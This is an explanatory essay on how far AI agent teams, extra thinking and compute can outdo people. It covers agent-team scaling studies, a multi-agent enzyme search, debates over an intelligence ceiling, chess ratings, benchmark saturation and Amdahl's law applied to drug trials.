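Most office and engineering work lies somewhere between a million invoices and a chain of a million moves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks of such work. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four team designs:

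- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator, itself an AI agent, assigns the work and checks it.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to one another.

The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every combination on a given benchmark used the same prompts and tools. Each team of agents had the same total budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

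| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
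| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect depended on whether the work could be usefully divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or examined operations, and the orchestrator combined the results. A single agent went through these sources in turn and covered too little. In Minecraft, crafting a wall only required looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, leaving one agent to do all the necessary work.

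Communication between agents used up much of the token budget. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. On an equal budget, that leaves about 670 tokens of reasoning per turn for the single agent, about 170 for the centralised team and about 110 for the hybrid team.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. They call this their most robust result, but the support is mixed. They measured the effect as an interaction between a single agent's success rate and team size, and it did not hold up when they allowed for the similarity of results within each benchmark. On the business tasks, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time, which doesn't fit the rule well. But the rule correctly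 predicted 15 of 16 cases in a check on the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures, drawn from the agents' transcripts, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. By the paper's other measure, teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Independent teams did worst because they had no step for comparing agents' answers, and so lacked the protection of a vote. An orchestrator reduced the rate at which agents lost track of earlier information to 8.3%, from a baseline of 16–25%. Hybrid teams, whose rules were more complicated, added misunderstandings and clashes over who should do what, at a rate of 12.4%.

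In a further test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the total and the amount per agent rose. But a team of 20 could use tokens inefficiently and still finish first. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares agent teams with firms, which can become more or less efficient as they grow, and recommends judging each added agent by its extra benefit and cost.

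Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed, so their study shows whether dividing a given amount of thinking among several agents is worthwhile. None of these numbers is an estimate of λ, the parallel penalty, which describes what happens when N copies bring N times as much thinking. A team of four with four times the budget might well have beaten the single agent on tasks where the team lost. The tasks were also short, and a job that takes one agent seven turns leaves little work to divide among a hundred. The results are a good reason not to use a team for everything, but they provide little evidence about how a thousand copies of a late-2026 model would perform on a project that would take one person decades.

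### The search for new enzymes

A biology project that Anthropic announced in September 2026 came closer to that scale. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases of genetic sequences double in size every four years. Ordinary software can search these databases only for features that someone has specified in advance, so experts usually have to look through the results for anything odd. The researchers wanted to see whether AI agents could do that part too.

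*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run that lasted 21.5 hours without human input. The team gave Claude Mythos 5 one research brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent did each task and another checked it, and the agents could add new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

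One report described an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a long series of repeats resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. An agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA near the gene, then counted them and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists later showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and its function is unknown.

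The usual figure of 950 agents is the rounded total of 949 sessions over the whole run, which used 215.6 million tokens. If the agents wrote all of those tokens, 28 agents writing continuously at 100 tokens a second could have produced them in the same time. By Epoch AI's conversions, the total equals between 80 and 900 days of one person's work, depending on whether a working day takes 2.7 million tokens or 240,000. A team of people would have struggled to finish that within a day. The job suited many copies because each agent could examine a family of genes without knowing what the others had found, and most of the communication consisted of filing reports.

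How much credit the agents deserve is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says they made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist, said that his team had already found the same pattern and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

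Both sides could be partly right. People chose the type of enzyme, the database and the system in which the agents worked, and afterwards decided which reports to pursue. That is a lot of guidance, even if nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes the argument that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is finding out what it does. On that view, the agents increased the amount of searching, but the laboratory work still has to be done. We also can't estimate λ from this run, because Anthropic reported no comparison with 10 agents or with one agent running for much longer.

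### What copies can share

Operators can duplicate an agent along with everything it has learned, so a thousand copies, unlike a thousand new employees, need no training. An operator can also save a copy just before a difficult decision and try several options from the same point. If the copies share a goal, managers don't have to worry that some of them are hiding mistakes or competing for promotion.

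These advantages should make coordination easier, which would raise λ. But they are greatest at the moment of copying, because the copies' knowledge diverges as soon as they start different tasks. Today copies mostly share what they have learned in text, which takes time to write and read and leaves things out. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might instead pass their internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it works) directly to one another, and that this could change how teams scale, but they did not test the idea.

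Sharing everything also has a drawback, because copies that start with the same memory have the same misunderstandings and are more likely to try the same idea first. Kim and colleagues estimate that more than one agent worked on 41% to 50% of subtasks in their teams, although elsewhere the paper defines the same figure as the similarity of the agents' outputs. Mixing different models, the obvious remedy, did not help much in their trial of 13 mixed teams on the web-search benchmark. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. In teams that debated, mixing added 2 points, a gain the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member.

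It is therefore still unknown whether exact copying raises λ. An experiment could settle this by having 10, 100 and 1,000 copies work on the same large project, with and without shared memory, on a budget proportional to their number. None of the studies described here ran such an experiment.

### Collectives as a route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues name large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. The others are scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and having AI improve AI. Several could operate at once.

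The parallel penalty is less of an obstacle to this route than it appears, because it applies to people as well. One proposed standard for ASI is to accomplish more in about one year than tens of thousands of experts would in ten. Suppose there are 20,000 experts, each copy is as good and as fast as one of them, and λ is 0.5 for both groups, so that a group's output grows with the square root of its size. The experts then count as 141 people, so the copies must count as 1,410 to match them in one year, which takes 2 million copies. OpenAI probably had more than 2 million worker equivalents in 2025, though not of expert quality. If the copies worked ten times as fast as people, 20,000 would be enough.

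The number of copies needed changes enormously if the copies coordinate better or worse than the experts. With λ at 0.5 for the experts and 0.3 for the copies, matching the experts in a year would take about 32 billion copies running at human speed. If λ for the copies were 0.7, it would take about 32,000. How well copies work together therefore matters at least as much for this route as how many copies the world's chips can run.

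Meyerson and colleagues argue that current models have almost all the raw intelligence they need, and that dividing work into very small pieces could achieve much of what people hope to get from larger models. Their experiment supports this for tasks where the plan is already known. Kim and colleagues are more doubtful about large teams because communication in their experiments grew faster than the number of agents, though they leave open whether large groups might organise themselves into specialists.

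A collective could tackle a problem that needs a new idea by making many attempts. If one copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the idea, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance. Copies of one model are not fully independent, so the real chance would be lower, and it would be zero if the model could not produce the idea at all. The collective must also recognise the right answer among a million candidates. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that with little computation. In the enzyme search, people still had to read the 19 reports and begin months of experiments on one of them.

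## Whether better thinking levels off near the human level

If a model can't solve a problem, running a million copies of it or running them faster won't help. The problem needs a system that thinks better. Several writers doubt that any system could think much better than people do. If they are right, a system could reach many times one person's capability only through greater speed and more copies.

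### The case for a ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, argues that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already fairly near it. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith reproduces on his economics blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", roughly how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can apply to new situations. The ratio has an optimum, since even a perfect learner needs some evidence. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is almost round. He accepts that machines will be faster and remember more, but thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

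Suppose a person needs 200 examples to learn a skill. If a perfect learner would need 100, no system can do more than twice as well as the person by this measure, but if it would need only two, a hundredfold improvement is possible. Chollet's posts include no measurement we could use to determine which number is closer to the truth.

Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, treats intelligence as many kinds of thinking that can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than us. Kelly expects engineers to face trade-offs, so that a mind built to do everything will be worse at each task than a mind specialised for it. He also argues that every ability must have a limit, because every physical quantity we know of, such as temperature, is finite, and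 he asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at that limit.

Even if every ability has a limit, that limit need not be near the human level. Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A supernova isn't infinitely hot, he writes, but nobody could survive one in a fire-resistant suit. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that machines will run into bottlenecks and plateaus of their own, but see no reason to expect these near the human range.

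Kelly's point about trade-offs is harder to dismiss, but engineers can combine specialised minds, as he expects them to. A system also does not have to beat people at everything to multiply what they can do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a strong lead in one or two abilities might give a decisive advantage. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

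### What differences between people can show

Chollet also argued in his earlier essay that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would gain exceptional power and solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and that in practice they don't.

Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for this to reveal much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no human could reach the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. No human could have reinvented all of Go strategy alone and then beaten the game's masters, so the best human performance did not limit what a learner could achieve.

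The benefits of intelligence also show little sign of fading at the top of the human range. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. About 1% of the general population holds a patent. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of a group selected as one in 10,000. Patents are a crude measure, and talented children may also get better teaching, but this pattern would not appear if the benefits stopped just above average ability.

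Sotala adds that several limits on human brains are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, neurons send signals slowly, and the brain uses a great deal of energy. It would be a coincidence if better thinking stopped being useful at exactly the level these limits allow. This is a good argument against assuming a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't establish how much higher the ceiling is.

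### How much people fail to notice

An example in Yudkowsky's reply helps separate tasks that leave room for improvement from those that don't. The task is to predict the flips of a coin that may be unfair. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule will give about 72.5% after 73 heads and 27 tails, so a superintelligence that knew the true figure would have almost no advantage.

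If the sequence instead repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule settles at a one-third chance of heads and never improves, while a person who spots the pattern can predict every flip. Laplace's rule is therefore close to optimal for the biased coin, like Chollet's ball when it is almost perfectly round, but far from optimal for the repeating pattern. The dispute is about how much of the world contains patterns that people miss, as Laplace's rule misses this one.

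Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion also quotes, think there are relatively few such tasks. Many real problems have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believe trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

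Sotala's review of human forecasting gives some support to the view that better thinking levels off near the human level. A large forecasting tournament graded participants by Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. After the first year, the best volunteers scored 0.25 and the other participants scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, the best had reached 0.07, the score of someone who always gives an 81% chance to the outcome that happens. A perfect forecaster would give that outcome 100%, so the room left for improvement is limited.

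But the same volunteers predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Better thinking may therefore help people see further ahead even where it can barely improve their scores on near events, although chaos limits how far anyone can see. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, whereas, according to research that Sotala cites, people simulating a situation in their heads usually handle only about three causal factors and six steps.

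Considering more variables helps a system only if it knows how they affect one another, and learning that takes feedback. Weather forecasters get feedback every day and develop real expertise, while intelligence analysts face a different question each time and may never learn whether they were right. An AI system would face the same shortage of feedback, though it could learn from far more past cases than any analyst could read. A good theory can also make more variables useful, as it did in weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had one.

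In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects to Chollet's claim that tools make up for our limited memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can think about only around seven of them at once. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables from 500, and some patterns don't appear in any group of seven. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from the interactions of all its parts. Biologists had failed to solve that problem for decades.

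The example partly supports Chollet too, since people built AlphaFold and now use it as a tool. What it does counts as a human ability only if we include what people can do with machines. Either way, the pattern was there and unaided people couldn't find it. Smith suspects that there are many such patterns, which he calls "cloud laws", too complicated for anyone to grasp but stable enough for a machine to use. Human language is his best example, because AI systems learned to use it fluently after researchers had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules. No one knows how many other fields are like language.

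Smith also thinks AI could add a great deal without reasoning better than people. The German company Zeiss makes extremely precise mirrors using thousands of small tricks, and no employee knows them all. A system that recorded and combined such tricks could spread or improve them much faster than people do.

### Chess above the human level

Chess shows what can happen after machines overtake people. Players' ratings predict their results. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point.

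| Rating lead | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 |
| 750 | 98.7% | 75 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 2,400 | 99.9999% | 1,000,000 |

The highest chess rating any person has achieved is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best chess programs are rated roughly 3600, more than 700 points higher. The comparison is approximate because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

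An engine rated 750 points above the champion should score 98.7% against the champion. If its programmers improve it by another 400 points, its expected score rises to 99.9%, a difference that would be hard to detect even over 100 games. Yet the new engine should score 91% against the old one. Anyone who tested engines only against people would conclude that progress had stopped.

Chess skill probably has a ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the top engines draw so often that tournament organisers start their games from unbalanced positions. This ceiling is well above the best human, even though people have studied the game for centuries and written down what they learned.

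On some tasks, a modest lead in skill may matter more than having a thousand times as many people. Yudkowsky describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. This was only one game, and a better way of choosing moves might have changed the result.

The implications of chess for business or medicine are much less clear. The rules of chess are complete and every game has a clear result, so a program can simulate the game perfectly and practise as much as its operators can afford. Sotala points out that a program that simulates human behaviour learns only what its own model of people already contains, and needs outside data to check that model. Recordings of human behaviour online provide a lot of such data, but testing a new drug or machine may require slow experiments.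 Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpassed people in chess, but regard it as one of the exceptions. Chess disproves the general claim that nothing can think far better than people, but we can't infer from it how many other tasks allow as much improvement beyond the human level.

### Tests that run out of room

Most tests of AI have the same problem as a match against the chess champion. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so, as with the biologist's chance of success, a system cannot score many times higher than people unless people do very badly. If a person scores 90%, a perfect system scores only 1.11 times as much.

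Counting errors rather than correct answers helps a little, because a system that goes from 90% to 99.9% makes a hundredth as many mistakes. But detecting that improvement requires thousands of questions and an almost flawless answer key. If the key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a perfect system would score about 95% and appear to have stopped improving.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) may show such a ceiling. Shukla plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 95%. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ operations, about three at 10²⁶, and less than one beyond 10²⁷. Shukla treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI and concludes that larger models alone won't reach it, but expects progress from other sources such as better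 designs and more thinking at the time of use.

Shukla's curve would have flattened whatever the models were like, because percentages stop at 100 and S-shaped curves level off by definition, as do the alternatives he tried. He anchored the curve to only two models. He also applied an exponent of 0.34 to compute, but in the study he took it from, that exponent is for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15. The paper is reasonable evidence that MMLU-Pro scores are nearing their maximum, but it provides almost no evidence about whether intelligence is nearing a limit.

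Progress looks very different on a measure with no maximum. METR (2026) estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time the task takes a person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. Kelly wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance growing exponentially, and this is a fairly clear example. But longer tasks are not necessarily harder. A model could become able to complete tasks twice as long by making fewer mistakes in ordinary work, without having any ideas that were beyond it before.

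Scores on Chollet's own tests can quickly reach their limit. One of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on it, and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). People could already solve every one of these worlds, so a perfect score shows that a system has caught up with people on this kind of puzzle, but not how far it could surpass them.

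### Spending more compute on one problem

A system can also think better by thinking for longer. If each extra dollar of computation kept improving the answer, an operator could get very good answers from a fairly ordinary model. METR (2026) tested this in July by comparing what agents and people achieve with the same budget. It uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an agent and people do equally well. The agent does better than people on budgets smaller than this, but worse on larger ones.

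The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had several AI models start from the 78th record and spend about $10,000 a run.

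GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that $10,000 worth of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%. The agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and about $3,000, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest.

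Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain because the second run tends to find the same improvements as the first. METR compares the agent to someone picking apples, who quickly collects those within reach and then gains little from more time under the tree. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more economical setup would have reduced that cost, but METR doubts that it would have raised the maximum gain.

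Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that the pattern is general and that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Economists describe the returns to spending with an elasticity, the percentage gain in value from spending 1% more. It works like the exponent λ in the parallel penalty. If the elasticity stayed at 0.1, a hundredfold gain would take 10²⁰ times the spending, so in practice spending more would barely improve the result. Agents can still be very valuable at that elasticity. An operator who spends the most profitable amount gets ten dollars of value for each dollar spent, but has no reason to spend much.

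These limits depend on the model. In METR's test, newer models gained something where older ones gained nothing, and The Decoder notes that METR did not include the models released just after them. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop shrinking faster than people's. People would then not become better value than agents at any budget, and an operator could keep paying for improvements for as long as people could have kept finding them.

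The wall also affects how researchers should measure progress. They often report a model's score at a budget so high that spending more no longer helps, but METR (2026) points out in another note that this score is not well defined if the model never stops improving. Researchers can instead choose a score and find the lowest cost of reaching it. That cost can fall a hundredfold even when the score can't rise, but it is undefined for a score the model cannot reach. Ord raises a related concern about the growing length of tasks that agents can do. If the cost of running the agents grows faster than the length of the tasks, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending, and the best agents become less competitive with people over time.

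### Proofs and freelance projects

The strongest evidence against a ceiling at the human level comes from mathematics. Noahpinion reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs settle a question open since the late 1970s by showing that some algebraic calculations cannot be done efficiently. A day later, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

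Many excellent mathematicians had worked on these problems with every tool they had, so the limit of mathematical ability can't be at the level of the best individuals. Chollet could reply that the systems succeeded through speed and memory, which he distinguishes from intelligence. A finished proof doesn't settle that, because a better idea or a much longer search may have produced it. The objection matters for the theory of intelligence, but much less for anyone who wants the problem solved. It matters more that a computer can check a proof, just as it can check the result of a chess game, so a system can learn from a vast number of attempts without waiting for real-world results.

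Results on ordinary paid work are weaker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same index, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

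The model therefore still falls short of professionals on almost three in five projects, in the same month that AI solved problems mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. As Kelly would expect, superhuman ability in one field doesn't bring human-level ability in all the others. But a score that doubles from one generation of models to the next gives no sign of a limit at the present level. The score can rise only another 2.4-fold before it reaches 100%. Agents would then match professionals on every project, but the index couldn't measure whether they could do a hundred times better.

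## The parts of a job that do not speed up

Agents that matched professionals on every freelance project would still have to wait for clients to answer their questions. Most jobs include some such waiting, and as the other parts get faster, it takes up a larger share of the total time.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup S of the whole job is the old time divided by the new:

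S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

In the biologist's project, p is 0.6 and s is 100, so S is about 2.5. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the job sped up | Speedup of the whole if that share is 100 times as fast | If it is a million times as fast | If it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 999 | 1,000 |
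| 99.9999% | 100 | 500,000 | 1 million |

If 90% of a job becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes ten times as fast. A hundredfold gain requires speeding up at least 99% of the job. For a millionfold gain, no more than a millionth of the job can still run at its original speed. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about seven seconds, which is less time than it takes to ask a colleague a question and get an answer.

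The formula is called Amdahl's law, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence and would alone have limited the speedup to 2.5 times. Amdahl thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so he put the limit at five to seven times. He also noted that engineers had overcome every earlier bottleneck, although it was hard to foresee how.

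*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. The formula was correct, but Gustafson's team had used larger problems on more processors. People with a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time rather than the old simulation in less time. Gustafson's speedups therefore measure the increase in work done in a given time, while Amdahl's law concerns the time needed for a fixed job.

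A biologist who thought 100 times as fast but still took the original 100 weeks could do 6,000 weeks' worth of thinking and 40 weeks of growing cells. By Gustafson's measure, that is about 60 times as much work as before. Whether the result would be 60 times as valuable depends on how far extra thinking can make up for having only one batch of cells.

### How well one input replaces another

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, as Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace*. But a bakery that runs out of flour from one mill can buy from another. Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how much a producer changes the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, and a laboratory responds by using 0.5% more thinking per experiment, the elasticity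 is 0.5.

A standard formula for output is Y = (a·T^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where T is the amount of thinking, E is the number of experiments, a is the weight on thinking, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ for an elasticity of σ. The table shows how output changes when thinking grows but the number of experiments stays fixed, with equal weight on both.

| Elasticity | Type | Output with 100 times the thinking | With a million times the thinking |
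|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements (planes and pilots) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 30 | 250,000 |
| 10 | Near substitutes (flour from two mills) | 47 | 460,000 |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output. At 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with the weight a in place of the share p. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1, output has no ceiling, but each doubling of thinking raises it by only 41%. Above 1, the shortage of experiments matters less and less. The elasticity is likely to be higher over a decade than over a month, because people need time to find methods that use fewer experiments.

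A person who directs AI also has to decide how to use the time it frees. The Scaffold's *The work that remains* describes a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which a job's output depends on the product of its tasks' qualities. If AI takes over nine of ten equally long tasks, the worker can spend ten times as long on the tenth. Amdahl's law describes a worker who uses that time to finish ten jobs instead of one, but in Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker might do one job much better.

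### The months of a drug trial

Developing a drug takes four to seven years of laboratory work and then an average of 10.5 years of clinical trials, according to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*. If AI made all the laboratory work instant, the whole process would be only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that biotechnology companies usually apply AI to one small part of the process, such as finding a promising molecule.

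Amodei thinks the trials could get shorter too, taking about a year in total for each drug. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, disagrees, citing the bone disease osteoporosis as an example. Phase III trials, the final, large-scale tests of a drug, usually follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years for this disease. The table breaks down a hypothetical version of such a trial, in which AI makes the paperwork and analysis instant and halves the time needed to find patients. The last column also assumes that regulators accept a two-year measurement of bone density instead of waiting for fractures.

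| Stage | Months today | Months with AI | With AI and bone density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and applications | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding patients | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Following patients | 48 | 48 | 24 |
| Analysis | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator's review | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **78** | **63** | **39** |

AI alone makes this trial 1.2 times as fast, and the change of measurement makes it twice as fast.

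Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The speed of the outside world accounts for most of the 48 months, since patients' bodies need time to respond and researchers must wait for fractures to happen. Complexity adds to the wait. Fractures are rare and depend on falls and other illnesses as well as bone strength, so researchers need thousands of patients to tell the drug's effect from chance.

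Drug developers can't skip clinical trials because they need the data. Amodei draws a comparison with particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. In medicine, Teslo writes, most AI systems are trained on data from animals and from cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to patients. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. Reliable predictions would require far more data from people, and collecting it means running more trials.

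Constraints from humans account for the review and some of the time spent finding patients. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, while American ones typically also need to go through the federal regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast. Physical laws such as the speed of light set absolute limits elsewhere, but they don't explain why trials are slow.

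Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7% of these drugs' Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet the trials still cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. This is good evidence that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. The evidence is weaker for drugs with much larger effects. If a drug prevented nearly every fracture,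 its benefit would be clear sooner, though delayed side effects would take just as long to appear.

AI could help find measurements that show a treatment's benefit early, but regulators still have to accept them. Getting them to accept bone density took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than on the science.

### Testing hypotheses one at a time

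Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much better thinking can help when every idea needs a test. A researcher chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r would pay off. With probability β the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. Here β stands for intelligence, and every test takes equally long. The chance that the next test pays off is β + (1 − β)r, so a machine with intelligence β₁ reaches its next success sooner than a person with β₂ by a factor of

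M = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

Suppose β is 0.9 for the machine and 0.1 for the person. If half the hypotheses would succeed, the machine is only 1.7 times as fast, because the person often succeeds by luck. If 5% would succeed, it is 6.2 times as fast. As that share approaches zero, the machine's advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, so it can never be more than nine times as fast, however hard the problem is.

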